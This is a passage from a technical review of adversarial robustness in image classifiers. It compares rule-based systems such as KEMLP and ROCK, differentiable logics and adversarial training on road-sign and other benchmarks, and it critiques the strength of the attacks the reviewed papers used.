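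KEMLP has one rule of each kind per sign (n = 1). In that case, the corrected bound guarantees only 63% even if both detectors are perfect, so it is almost uninformative about the tested system. A second theorem gives a condition that guarantees adding rules will improve on the main network. For the plain network at a budget of 8/255, with half of all inputs attacked and the same t and f, meeting that condition would take about 22 detectors of each kind. The rules can still help without meeting it, but only the experiments can provide evidence that they do.

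The assumption of independent errors is a bigger problem. In KEMLP, every detector depends on GrabCut, and the two octagon detectors look at the same border pixels with the same network architecture. If an attack made GrabCut cut out the wrong region in a fifth of the images, all the detectors would receive a useless picture at the same time. If the main network were also fooled on those images, adding detectors could not raise accuracy above about 80%.

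The experiments also contradict the assumption that attacks leave t and f unchanged. In the white-box tests, the attacker ignored the detectors, yet the accuracy of the plain network with rules fell from 98.28% on clean images to 26.13% at the largest attack budget. Changes designed to fool the main network must also have misled many of the detectors.

*CARE* (2022), a later system tested on the same 12 signs among other data, attributes part of its robustness to low transfer, meaning that an attack on one of its networks often fails to fool the others. This is some evidence that the networks' errors are independent when an attacker targets only one of them. Independence is much less plausible when an attacker targets several at once, because that attacker is trying to make the errors occur together.

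### Each method alone

Gürel and colleagues adversarially trained the main network with forty-step PGD at L-infinity budgets of 4, 8, 16 and 32 levels out of 255. Training made no progress at the two largest budgets, so they raised the budget gradually. They then tested all networks against PGD with 1,000 steps of one level each. The table gives accuracy in percent when the training and test budgets are equal.

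| Budget | Neither | Rules | Adversarial training | Both | Clean, adversarial training | Clean, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 67.31 | 85.39 | 87.94 | 92.80 | 97.94 | 97.89 |
| 8/255 | 43.13 | 71.76 | 71.76 | 81.58 | 93.72 | 96.79 |
| 16/255 | 13.50 | 48.89 | 55.99 | 67.98 | 84.54 | 94.68 |
| 32/255 | 3.63 | 26.13 | 29.04 | 41.90 | 74.74 | 91.46 |

Adversarial training beat rules by 2.6, 7.1 and 2.9 percentage points at test budgets of 4, 16 and 32. At 8 the two methods tied, each classifying 2,790 of the 3,888 test images correctly (71.76%). The choice of training budget hardly affects this result. The best adversarially trained network at a test budget of 8 scored 71.89%, and the best at 16 scored 56.22%.

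Rules reduced clean accuracy less than adversarial training did. The plain network scored 99.38% without rules and 98.28% with them, while adversarial training lowered clean accuracy to between 97.94% and 74.74%. At a budget of 8, rules are the better choice by this test because robust accuracy is equal and clean accuracy is 4.6 points higher. If clean and robust accuracy count equally, rules also have the higher average at budgets of 16 (73.6 to 70.3) and 32 (62.2 to 51.9), but the lower average at 4 (91.8 to 92.9).

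The clean score of 98.28% may come from a different system than the robust scores beside it. For all seven main networks, KEMLP's clean accuracy is identical to two decimals at adversarial ratios of 0.8 and 0.2. Different weights should change at least a few answers, so the clean scores may all come from a single setting. If so, the system that relied heavily on its detectors could have lost more clean accuracy than the table shows.

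In their abstract, Gürel and colleagues claim that KEMLP is more robust than adversarial training, including against attacks with a bounded budget. The table does not support this for rules alone at any of the four matched L-infinity budgets. It does support the claim for the combination, which they test by comparing each adversarially trained network with the same network plus rules. Their conference slides claim improvements of "more than 50%". In the white-box L-infinity tests, the only gain of that size was 53.65 points, over a network trained on a different kind of attack that scored 9.75% without rules.

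### Both methods together

The interaction is the gain from adding rules to an adversarially trained network, minus the gain from adding them to a plain one:

$$I = (A_{\text{both}} - A_{\text{adv}}) - (A_{\text{rules}} - A_{\text{plain}})$$

At a budget of 8, rules add 28.63 points to the plain network (from 43.13 to 71.76) and 9.82 points to the adversarially trained one (from 71.76 to 81.58). Rules still help the adversarially trained network, but by 18.81 points less, or about a third as much.

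Part of this shortfall is unavoidable, because the interaction would be zero only if the combination reached 71.76 + 28.63 = 100.39% accuracy. A network that already gets most images right has less room to improve, so equal gains in points can be impossible even when two methods correct completely different errors.

Error reduction, the share of a network's errors that the rules remove, allows for this. The plain network got 56.87% of the attacked images wrong, and the rules reduced that to 28.24%, removing about 50% of the errors. They reduced the adversarially trained network's error rate from 28.24% to 18.42%, removing about 35%. By this measure, the rules help the trained network somewhat less, but the difference is much smaller than the roughly threefold gap in percentage points gained. If they had removed half of its errors too, the combination would have scored about 86% instead of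 81.58%.

Gains in points measure how many more images the system gets right, so they are useful for deciding whether the rules are worth adding. Error reduction is more useful for judging whether the two methods correct the same mistakes. The next table gives both measures for each budget.

| Budget | Interaction, points | Accuracy needed for zero interaction | Errors removed, plain network | Errors removed, trained network |
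|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | −13.22 | 106.02% | 55% | 40% |
| 8/255 | −18.81 | 100.39% | 50% | 35% |
| 16/255 | −23.40 | 91.38% | 41% | 27% |
| 32/255 | −9.64 | 51.54% | 23% | 18% |

At 16 and 32, the combination could have reached zero interaction but fell well short of it, so the two methods seem to overlap to some degree. Some images may be hard for every network because they are dark or blurred, and many of these are probably among the images that still fool a trained network.

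Adding the rules also restored much of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training. It rose from 84.54% to 94.68% at a training budget of 16, and from 74.74% to 91.46% at 32. Clean accuracy is measured without an attack, so these gains do not depend on the quality of the attacks.

In the combined system, Gürel and colleagues used adversarial training only for the main network and trained the 18 detectors in the ordinary way.

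### Attacks and corruptions that the training did not include

Gürel and colleagues also tested five attacks that don't use an L-infinity budget, each at two strengths. These attacks search for the most harmful fog, snow, JPEG distortion, striped (Gabor) noise or elastic warping. As before, the attacker used only the main network's gradients. The table gives percent accuracy under each attack at the greater strength, then under three ordinary corruptions that involve no attacker. The adversarially trained network was trained with a budget of 8.

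| Change to the image | Neither | Rules | Adversarial training | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog attack | 34.18 | 62.83 | 23.56 | 63.97 | +11.76 |
| Snow attack | 24.54 | 53.22 | 34.93 | 57.07 | −6.54 |
| JPEG attack | 27.01 | 63.40 | 26.16 | 68.70 | +6.15 |
| Gabor attack | 32.41 | 65.20 | 53.76 | 68.90 | −17.65 |
| Elastic attack | 24.31 | 52.37 | 24.46 | 49.31 | −3.21 |
| Ordinary fog | 76.23 | 78.14 | 59.05 | 67.41 | +6.45 |
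| Changed contrast | 57.61 | 72.43 | 31.97 | 66.69 | +19.90 |
| Changed brightness | 85.52 | 89.58 | 78.47 | 85.91 | +3.38 |

Rules alone did much better on road signs than adversarial training alone. They beat all four adversarially trained networks in nine of the ten attack settings and tied with the best of them in the tenth. This fits the argument that a rule about shape doesn't depend on a distance metric, although the attacks still weren't designed with the detectors in mind.

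The corruptions are better evidence because they involve no attacker whose strength could differ between the two methods. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on all three corruptions, by more than 25 points on changed contrast, while rules raised it each time. However, these are the only three of 15 corruptions that reduced the plain network's accuracy by more than 10 points, so the results may not hold for corruptions in general.

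Combining the two methods can work less well than using one alone, even when their interaction is positive. On changed contrast the interaction is +19.90, the highest in the table, but the combination scored 66.69% and rules alone scored 72.43%. The interaction is positive there because adversarial training lowered the score so much and adding the rules recovered part of the loss. The interaction is strongly negative against the Gabor attack, where adversarial training helped most.

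### Stickers on stop signs

For the physical attack, Gürel and colleagues took black and white stickers that earlier researchers had designed to fool a road-sign classifier. They pasted these digitally onto the same 40 photographs of stop signs that those researchers had used. Each sign is worth 2.5 percentage points, so the results are easier to judge as counts.

| Main network | Correct alone, of 40 | Correct with rules, of 40 |
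|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2 | 35 |
| Adversarial training, 8/255 | 15 | 36 |
| Adversarial training, 16/255 | 20 | 36 |
| DOA, 5 × 5 patch | 36 | 40 |
| DOA, 7 × 7 patch | 13 | 40 |

DOA is adversarial training for attacks that cover part of an image. During training, it searches for where a small square would do the most harm, then uses PGD to fill the square with the worst pattern. This makes it a fairer baseline than L-infinity training, which does not prepare a network for stickers.

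DOA alone, with the smaller patch, got 36 of the 40 signs right, and rules alone got 35. A difference of one sign doesn't show that either is better. Adding rules to the DOA network corrected its four remaining errors, but that could also be luck. If four answers changed and each was equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would improve one time in 16. Adding rules to the plain network raised its score from 2 to 35, a gain far too large to be luck.

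Whether the rules helped the plain network or the DOA-trained network more depends on the scale. The rules added 82.5 points to the plain network and 10 to the network trained with the 5 × 5 version of DOA, an interaction of 10 − 82.5 = −72.5 points. But they removed 33 of the plain network's 38 errors (87%) and all four of the DOA network's errors. By error reduction, then, the rules worked slightly better on the DOA network, though the evidence for this is only four signs.

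The stickers came from the earlier study and were not redesigned for each network or for the rules. Stop signs are also an easy case for the rules, because stickers on the face of a sign don't change its octagonal outline. An attacker who knew about the octagon detectors would try to disrupt the edge of the sign instead.

### An attack that ignores the detectors

The white-box attacks used the gradients of only the main network, one of KEMLP's 19 networks. KEMLP had also learned its weights with an adversarial ratio of 0.8, which in effect prepared it for errors by the main network. The tie at 71.76% therefore compares adversarial training under a full attack with KEMLP under a partial one, and KEMLP's true robust accuracy may be lower.

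Gürel and colleagues explain that some parts of the system, such as GrabCut, are not differentiable, so an attacker can't compute gradients through the whole system. But an attacker could approximate the gradients, for example by holding GrabCut's mask fixed and using the detectors' probabilities instead of their yes-or-no outputs. The attacker could then use these gradients to change the image in a way that lowers the sum in the formula above, run GrabCut again on the changed image, and repeat.

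Instead, they attacked the whole system as a black box. They used KEMLP to label the original training images, trained a substitute network on those labels, and attacked the substitute. They then tested every model on the same attacked images. The table gives accuracy in percent, again with matching training budgets.

| Budget | Neither | Rules | Adversarial training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
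| 4/255 | 81.17 | 89.76 | 94.42 | 95.88 |
| 8/255 | 60.52 | 76.18 | 87.11 | 89.40 |
| 16/255 | 37.60 | 56.07 | 77.13 | 78.06 |
| 32/255 | 24.28 | 37.50 | 66.08 | 65.23 |

On these shared images, adversarial training beats rules by margins from 4.7 points at the smallest budget to 28.6 at the largest. Adding rules to an adversarially trained network gains at most 2.3 points and loses 0.85 at a budget of 32. The advantage of rules on unseen attacks also shrinks. Rules alone beat the network trained at 8/255 in only six of the same ten attack settings, including all four with fog or snow.

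This test is fairer, but it is still a weak attack on the rules. The substitute has the same architecture as the main network and no separate detectors. KEMLP's labels for ordinary road signs are nearly always correct, so a network trained on them learns little about how the rules behave under attack. The attack was less effective against the rules than the white-box attack on the main network, leaving accuracy at 76.18% instead of 71.76% at a budget of 8.

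Gürel and colleagues conclude from the black-box results that the robustness does not come only from gradient masking. The results are consistent with that but don't prove it, because no attack in the study computed a gradient through the detectors or the factor graph. Nobody has therefore checked whether those gradients would help an attacker.

### Later tests on the same signs

The main attack results in *CARE* have the same weakness. The attacker fools the main network, and the whole system then classifies the resulting images. CARE trains its networks on noisy images and combines their outputs with another network that has learned the rules. At the noise level where it did best, it kept 79.8%, 58.8% and 52.5% accuracy on road signs at L2 budgets of 0.6, 1.2 and 1.8. SWEEN, a group of networks without rules, kept 78.0%, 58.2% and 46.1%. At the two smaller budgets, most of the improvement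 over a single network could therefore come from having several networks rather than from the rules.

*COLEP* (2024) goes further and attacks the main network and the detectors together. It gives a set of possible signs rather than a single answer, and aims for the set to contain the correct sign at least 90% of the time. At an L2 budget of 0.25, its sets contained the correct sign 97.0% of the time and had 2.13 signs on average. A comparable system without rules scored 96.8% with 2.36 signs. Rules therefore helped a little even against an attacker who targeted the detectors. (The paper lists exactly the same figures for PGD and AutoAttack on road signs, so one of the two may be a copying error.)

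This attack was not very strong. Spread evenly over the image, its budget would change each colour value by about one level out of 255, compared with at least four in the KEMLP tests. Like the attack that Chen and Zhao used, it is also designed to fool each network separately, which can waste part of the budget on combinations that the rules reject. COLEP's road-sign tests do not include an adversarially trained network either. There seems to be no published attack on all of KEMLP's networks at once, so it is unknown how far below 71.76% such an attack would lower the rules' score.

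## Can both be written into one training objective?

Gürel and colleagues applied adversarial training and rules to separate parts of one system. A single network can also learn from both at once if its training loss combines an attack with a rule penalty. The designer then has to choose whether to measure the penalty on the clean image, on an image attacked to change the label, or on an image attacked to break the rule.

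### Three objectives

Let L be the classification loss, v the violation of the rule and λ the weight of the rule. The clean-rule objective adds a penalty on the unattacked image to ordinary adversarial training:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y) + \lambda\, v(f_\theta(x))\Big]$$

The first term is the Mądry objective. The second applies the rule only to clean images.

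The shared-attack objective measures the violation on the attacked image that adversarial training has already produced:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(f_\theta(x+\delta_L),y) + \lambda\, v(f_\theta(x+\delta_L))\Big], \qquad \delta_L = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)$$

Checking the rule on the attacked image adds almost no computation, because the network has to score that image anyway. But the attack is optimized only for its effect on the label, so the image may still satisfy the rule.

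The rule-attack objective runs a separate search for the input that most violates the rule:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(f_\theta(x),y) + \lambda \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} v(f_\theta(x+\delta))\Big]$$

PGD works as before, except that each step increases the constraint violation instead of the classification loss. The classification loss applies only to the clean image, so this objective includes no attack on the label. Adding a label attack means running two attacks on every image, which nearly doubles the computation.

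A toy example with the rule "a stop sign is an octagon" and a photograph of a stop sign shows how much the two attacks can differ. The attacker controls one number, t, between −0.2 and 0.2. The "stop sign" score is 0.7 + t and the "octagon" score is 0.75 − t. The violation is the "stop sign" score multiplied by one minus the "octagon" score, the product formula that Melacci and colleagues used.

| Image | t | Stop sign | Octagon | Classification loss | Violation |
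|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.175 |
| Attack on the label | −0.2 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.025 |
| Attack on the rule | +0.2 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.405 |

The attacks move t in opposite directions. Under the shared-attack objective, the violation is only 0.025, less than on the clean image, so the rule hardly affects training. Under the rule-attack objective, the violation is 0.405, but at a point where the network is more confident in the right label, so training there does not prepare it for an attack that lowers its confidence in "stop sign". A single attack on the sum L + λv also reaches only one of the two points, t = −0.2 when λ is 1 and t = +0.2 when λ is 2.

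The direction of the rule matters too. For the reverse rule, "an octagonal sign is a stop sign", both attacks give t = −0.2, so the shared attack is enough. The violation there is 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475.

### Adversarial training as a rule

Adversarial training can be written as the rule that nearby inputs get the same label. In *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) express both methods in the form "whenever the input lies in region P, the output must satisfy condition Q". For robustness, P is the set of valid images within ε of a training image, and Q requires the output to stay about the same. For the octagon rule, P can be the same set, and Q relates two of the network's scores.

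TRADES has the same form as the rule-attack objective, with β in place of λ and the Kullback–Leibler divergence in place of the violation, so the two methods can share everything except the rule they enforce. The robustness rule in TRADES needs only a distance and a perturbation budget, with no domain knowledge about stop signs.

*Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes four ways to make "the same label" precise.

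| Definition | What must hold for every image within ε |
|---|---|
| Classification robustness | The correct label has the highest score |
| Strong classification robustness | The correct label's score exceeds a threshold |
| Standard robustness | The output differs from the clean output by at most a fixed amount |
| Lipschitz robustness | The output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input |

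Suppose a network gives a handwritten 7 a probability of 51% of being a 7. An attack that lowers this to 49% can flip the label, which breaks classification robustness, but the output has barely changed, so standard robustness holds. An attack that raises it to 91% keeps the label correct but changes the output a lot, which breaks standard robustness. Casadio and colleagues treat adversarial training as training for standard robustness. That describes TRADES well, but the Mądry loss compares the attacked output with the correct label, which is closer to classification robustness.

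### Scoring every model on every property

Casadio and colleagues then trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST and ten classes of the German road signs, penalizing violations of one definition at a time and using PGD to find them. The table gives the percentage of test images for which a verifier, a program that checks every input within the budget, proved the property.

| Trained for | Fashion-MNIST, classification | Fashion-MNIST, standard | Road signs, classification | Road signs, standard |
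|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Strong classification | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Standard | 2.0 | 65.8 | 3.0 | 24.0 |
| Lipschitz | 34.0 | 100.0 | 4.5 | 97.0 |

Training for standard robustness greatly improved standard robustness but barely changed classification robustness. The network trained for Lipschitz robustness did even better on standard robustness, partly because the Lipschitz rule was stricter. At the ε of 0.1 used in training, it let the output change by at most 1, while the standard rule allowed a change of 10. The strong classification rule may have done badly because it was too lenient. It required a score above 0.52, which is a majority if the scores are probabilities, but these networks output raw scores of up to 100.

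Adversarial training was not part of the verified comparison. In separate PGD tests, it protected best against attacks on standard and strong classification robustness, ahead of every rule penalty. Its clean accuracy also fell the most, from 88.2% to 85.1% on Fashion-MNIST and from 92.4% to 83.5% on road signs. The Lipschitz network scored 86.6% and 93.1%. So each method only tends to do best on the property it optimises, and how strictly the designer sets each rule can outweigh that tendency.

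A fair test should therefore score all four models (plain, rules, adversarial training, both) on clean accuracy, robust accuracy, and how often they satisfy the rule when an attack targets it. Rule satisfaction is misleading on its own because a network that gives the same output for every image has perfect standard robustness but gets 10% of CIFAR-10 right.

### Training on inputs that break the rule

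DL2, which Fischer and colleagues introduced in 2019, is an early system for the rule-attack objective. Its differentiable logic translates logical formulas into a loss that gradients can pass through. "a is at most b" becomes max(a − b, 0), "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication, so a loss of zero means the formula holds. To train on a rule that must hold for all inputs near an image, DL2 uses PGD to look for a counterexample.

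Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023), in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, recount some of DL2's original results for rules applied only to the training data. On CIFAR-10, DL2 raised satisfaction of class-similarity rules, such as "a car is more like a truck than a dog", from 93.67% to 99.68%. The network trained without DL2 had nearly learned these rules already, so training with them could add little.

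The larger study, *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints* (Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, 2024), searched for counterexamples within a budget. The table gives clean accuracy, then the share of attacked images on which the rule held, both in percent. MNIST is a dataset of handwritten digits. Where the fuzzy logics gave different results, the last column shows those for Łukasiewicz.

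| Rule and dataset | Plain | DL2 | Fuzzy logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output stays similar, MNIST | 99.17 / 0.02 | 92.97 / 80.82 | 91.02 / 93.47 |
| Output stays similar, Fashion-MNIST | 89.79 / 0.02 | 79.22 / 58.14 | 75.23 / 86.89 |
| Groups of signs, German road signs | 98.66 / 63.61 | 98.27 / 88.61 | 98.05 / 94.21 |
| Similar classes, CIFAR-10 | 62.83 / 36.96 | 65.54 / 61.69 | 18.66 / 97.07 |

Requiring the output to stay similar, which is standard robustness, lowered clean accuracy by 6 to 15 points. The rule about groups of road signs lowered it by less than one point. This rule requires the total probability of each group, such as danger signs or speed limits, to be either below 2% or above 98%. It is much easier to satisfy because it doesn't depend on the correct label, so a network that confidently classifies a danger sign as a speed limit still satisfies it.

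The 94.21% is therefore not a robust accuracy. The study reports no robust accuracy for that network and includes no network trained on the Mądry objective for comparison. The results show that a network can learn to satisfy a rule under attack, but not that satisfying the rule keeps the predicted label correct. Casadio and colleagues included adversarial training but did not combine it with a rule. None of these studies fills all four cells, so nobody can calculate the interaction from them.

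The method also works outside image classification. Flinkow and colleagues used the 2025 framework to train a small network to steer a gliding drone by shifting its centre of mass. One rule requires the output to stay between 0.184 and 0.190 when the drone is near the intended path at a suitable pitch angle. Under attack, the plain network never satisfied this rule. With DL2, the network satisfied it 95.31% of the time, but its typical prediction error nearly tripled.

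### When the two terms conflict

In the toy example, the classification loss and the rule penalty push the "stop sign" score in opposite directions. On the clean image, the loss pushes the score up with a slope of 1/0.7, or about 1.43. On the image that most violates the rule, the penalty pushes it down with a slope of 0.45λ. If training moves the score equally on both images, any λ above about 3.2 makes the network less confident that a real stop sign is a stop sign. The penalty also pushes the "octagon" score up, which is the intended repair, but training changes whichever score is easier to change.

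The weight λ is hard to choose well. Flinkow and colleagues tried 15 weights from 0 to 10 in their 2023 experiments, which applied the rules only to clean images. The best weight ranged from 0.4 to 10 depending on the dataset and the logic, and results rose and fell irregularly as the weight changed. They warn that a poor weight can make a bad logic look better than a good one. A comparison of rules with adversarial training could mislead in the same way if only one of them is well tuned.

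Their 2024 study uses GradNorm, which adjusts the weights during training so that neither term's gradient becomes much larger than the other's. The 2026 paper on Quantitative Linear Logic sets λ in proportion to the ratio of the two gradient lengths. If the classification gradient has length 2 and the rule gradient has length 0.5, a λ of 4 makes them equal. This balances only their lengths, so they still cancel if they point in opposite directions.

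A more damaging conflict arises when the network satisfies an "if–then" rule by making its "if" part false. The CIFAR-10 rules in the table have the form "if 'cat' has a score of at least 10%, then 'dog' scores at least as high as 'frog'", with one rule per class. The network trained with Łukasiewicz logic kept these rules on 97.07% of attacked images but classified only 18.66% of clean images correctly. Accuracy fell to 13.06%, barely above guessing, with the Reichenbach logic, which measures violations of an "if–then" rule with the same product formula as in the toy example. Flinkow and colleagues explain that the network learned to give "cat" a low score even when the image showed a cat.

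It can't do this for all ten classes at once, because ten probabilities that add up to 100% can't all be below 10%. The low accuracy would be consistent with a network that puts most of its probability on the same one or two classes for nearly every image.

The 2023 study used nearly the same rules and the same Reichenbach formula on clean images, and rule satisfaction rose from 48.65% to 80.51% with no drop in accuracy. The collapse came when the rules had to hold under attack with a budget of 24/255, three times the usual one for CIFAR-10. Other settings had also changed, including how the weights were chosen, so the attack may not be the only cause.

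Accuracy does not always reveal the shortcut. On MNIST, Flinkow and colleagues tested a rule made of two if-then statements, one for even digits and one for odd digits, each of which should apply to about half the images. With four of the logics, the "if" part of one statement was false on every image. Clean accuracy still stayed near the plain network's 91%, and rule satisfaction under attack was above 99%. A study of this kind should therefore also report how often the "if" part is true.

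Adding ordinary adversarial training might help with this, because it penalises a low score for the correct label on attacked images too. That would be a reason to combine the two methods, but none of these experiments tested whether it helps.

### When the search for violations stalls

Rule attacks can also fail for lack of a gradient. In the toy example, DL2 could express the octagon rule as "the 'stop sign' score is at most the 'octagon' score". On the clean image the scores are 0.70 and 0.75, so the rule holds and the DL2 loss is zero. The loss stays zero for small changes in either direction, so an attack that starts from the clean image has no gradient, even though t = 0.2 breaks the rule by 0.35. An attack with a random start finds the violation only if t starts above 0.025.

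Quantitative Linear Logic, which Flinkow and colleagues proposed in 2026, avoids this by keeping the sign of the difference. The clean image then has a value of −0.05, which means the rule holds by a small margin. The slope is 2 everywhere, so the attack can follow it toward a violation while the rule still holds.

The choice of logic can have a very large effect on measured robustness. On MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.2, networks trained with Gödel fuzzy logic to keep the correct label on top did so on 94.7% of attacked images. But a verifier found violations for almost all the images it checked, proving the property for none and leaving 0.4% undecided. Networks trained with Quantitative Linear Logic scored only 67.7% under attack, but the verifier proved the property for 46.0% of images on average, with wide variation between training runs.

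A researcher who relied only on the attack scores would have picked the wrong logic. The attack on each network seems to have used that network's own logic, so gradient masking again made the attacks weakest on the networks with the flattest losses.

### Attacking concepts instead of labels

The rules in these experiments relate scores that the network already outputs. *Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth and Schwalbe, 2025) proposes attacking rules about concepts such as "red" and "octagonal", which a road-sign classifier may detect internally without including them in its output. The method would attach small linear classifiers to the hidden layers of a trained network to read out these concepts. An attack on the rule "red and octagonal implies stop sign" searches for an image in which the network detects both concepts but no stop sign.

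They prove that an ordinary attack on the label is the special case in which the "if" part is always true. Adding concepts can only shrink the set of outputs that count as a successful attack. They therefore expect the search to be more efficient and that retraining on the resulting images could improve both robustness and consistency with the rules.

These are hypotheses, since this is a position paper without experiments, though tests are planned on MNIST, road signs and ImageNet. With fewer possible successes, a successful attack could also be harder to find. The closest evidence is from experiments by Flinkow and colleagues, where attacking rules about labels usually improved rule satisfaction but sometimes ruined accuracy. Dankworth and Schwalbe also note that retraining might destroy the concept outputs that the attack relies on.

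Retraining only on images that break such a rule has a further problem. An attack that hides both the octagon and the stop sign satisfies the rule, so the search would miss it. Coordinated changes of this kind got past the rule-based checks of Melacci and colleagues, and a network retrained this way would not have been trained against them.

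## Does recognising objects by their parts add to adversarial training?

Part-based classifiers find an object's parts in the image and use them to identify the object. Two studies combined them with adversarial training. With ordinary PGD training, recognising parts added less than two percentage points of robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255. It added more with other versions of adversarial training, and in one study it also recovered much of the clean accuracy that adversarial training loses.

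### How ROCK scores an image

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness*, based ROCK on a theory from psychology that people recognise objects by dividing them into components. ROCK starts with a segmentation network, which labels each position in the image rather than the image as a whole. On a grid of 28 × 28 positions, the network gives each position a probability for every part of every class, such as "bird head" or "cat torso", and one for background. ROCK then computes a score for each class in four steps:

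1. It considers only the parts of that class. A position counts as background if its background probability is at least as high as the class's part probabilities added together. Otherwise, the position gets the most probable part.
2. It keeps the largest connected region of each part and discards the others as likely errors.
3. It checks which regions touch and compares these links with a hand-written list of rules. For example, a bird's head should touch its torso.
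4. It adds up the points for all the rules that hold.

$$S_c = \sum_r w_r\, m_r\, P_r$$

Here m_r is 1 if the two parts in rule r touch and 0 if they don't. P_r is the sum of the part probabilities over both regions, and w_r is a weight based on how often the link occurs in the training images. The predicted class is the one with the highest score.

Suppose "bird" has two rules, head–torso with a weight of 0.7 and torso–leg with a weight of 0.3. The probabilities add up to 18 over the head, 48 over the torso and 5 over the leg. If both links are present, the score is 0.7 × 66 + 0.3 × 53, or about 62. Suppose an attack then turns the few positions between the head and the torso into background. The first rule now adds nothing and the score drops to about 16, although the network still finds all three parts.

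A wrong class can also easily satisfy the rules. If an attack relabels a cat's head and torso as a dog's, the two parts still touch, as the rules require. On one of the datasets, all four-legged animals share the same rules, so only the segmentation network can distinguish one breed of dog from another.

### ROCK without adversarial training

Li and colleagues built two of their datasets from photographs with labelled parts. Pascal-Part-C has 10 classes and 8,609 images, and PartImageNet-C has 125 classes and 20,509 images. They compared ROCK with an ordinary ResNet-50 and a modified one. The modified ResNet-50 is the fairer baseline because it has the same backbone as ROCK and needs about as much computation. The table gives accuracy in percent, and robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack.

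| Dataset | Budget | ResNet-50 | Matched network | ROCK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal-Part-C | Clean | 80.0 | 80.0 | 80.7 |
| Pascal-Part-C | 1/255 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 23.3 |
| Pascal-Part-C | 2/255 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| PartImageNet-C | Clean | 62.1 | 66.3 | 66.7 |
| PartImageNet-C | 0.5/255 | 19.3 | 22.2 | 28.7 |
| PartImageNet-C | 1/255 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 9.2 |

ROCK is clearly more robust than the networks without parts, and it loses no clean accuracy. But the attack budgets are tiny, and at 2/255 little of its robustness remains.

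### ROCK with adversarial training

Li and colleagues then trained all the models adversarially with a budget of 8/255, using four training recipes. The simplest was ordinary PGD training. The strongest was TRADES, modified to also perturb the network's weights during training and average the weights over time. The next table gives robust accuracy in percent under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Dataset | Training | ResNet-50 | Matched network | ROCK |
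|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal-Part-C | PGD | 25.4 | 25.5 | 26.8 |
| Pascal-Part-C | Strongest recipe | 26.3 | 25.1 | 31.7 |
| PartImageNet-C | PGD | 10.5 | 10.4 | 11.8 |
| PartImageNet-C | Strongest recipe | 11.5 | 9.7 | 17.3 |

With PGD training, ROCK leads the matched network by 1.3 and 1.4 points on the two datasets. Pascal-Part-C has only about 860 test images, so 1.3 points is about 11 images and could easily be chance. With the strongest recipe, ROCK leads by 6.6 and 7.6 points, which is too much to put down to chance. Its clean accuracy is also a point higher on both datasets.

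The larger leads arise because the strongest recipe helped ROCK, while the matched network did slightly worse with it than with PGD training. Li and colleagues used the same TRADES setting, β = 6, for every model, which may have suited ROCK better. Tuning the baseline separately might have narrowed the gap. With a larger backbone, ResNeXt-101, the strongest recipe gave 28.8% without parts and 33.1% with them on Pascal-Part-C, a lead of 4.3 points.

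### Why these results do not give an interaction

On Pascal-Part-C, ROCK leads the matched network by 19.4 points without adversarial training, against an attacker with a budget of 1/255. With the strongest adversarial training recipe, it leads by 6.6 points against an attacker with a budget of 8/255. Because the budgets differ, the difference between these gains, −12.8 points, is not a valid measure of the interaction between ROCK and adversarial training.

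The results do limit how large or small the interaction at 8/255 could be. Every change that fits a budget of 2/255 also fits one of 8/255, so a network can't score higher at 8/255 than at 2/255. Without adversarial training, the matched network would therefore score 0% at 8/255 and ROCK would score at most 5.7%, a gain of between 0 and 5.7 points. If the scores with adversarial training are accurate, the interaction is between −4.4 and +1.3 points for PGD training, and between +0.9 and +6.6 points for the strongest recipe.

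### Extra labels or rules?

ROCK is trained on part labels that the ordinary networks don't receive, so its lead may come from those labels rather than from its rules. Li and colleagues tested this by removing one component at a time from the version of ROCK that had no adversarial training. The table shows percent accuracy on Pascal-Part-C under forty-step PGD and includes the matched network for comparison.

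| Model | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched network, class labels only | 80.0 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| Segmentation of whole objects | 82.2 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| Segmentation of parts, no rules | 84.8 | 19.4 | 1.7 |
| Parts and rules, equal weights | 81.1 | 27.5 | 8.1 |
| ROCK | 80.7 | 28.2 | 8.6 |

At 1/255, learning to outline whole objects adds 9.0 points, part labels add 5.0, the rules add 8.1 and their weights add 0.7. Outlining and part labels therefore account for more than half of the total gain of 22.8 points. The rules also lower clean accuracy by 3.7 points, which Li and colleagues attribute to training the segmentation network without the rules. On PartImageNet-C at 0.5/255, part labels and rules add 3.0 points each.

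Other work suggests that detailed labels can help on their own. *Feature Averaging* (2024) reports theory and experiments in which finer labels improved robust classification.

The gain from the rules is the least certain part of this result. The factor m_r jumps between 0 and 1, which masks part of the gradient, so some of the 8.1 points may come from a weaker attack. The ablation also doesn't show which component helps an adversarially trained network, because none of these models had adversarial training.

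### Were the attacks on ROCK strong enough?

Li and colleagues designed five attacks that work around the missing gradient. Four target the segmentation network, pushing each position away from its correct part, towards the parts in another image, towards background, or towards a random part. The fifth attacks the final score with m_r left out.

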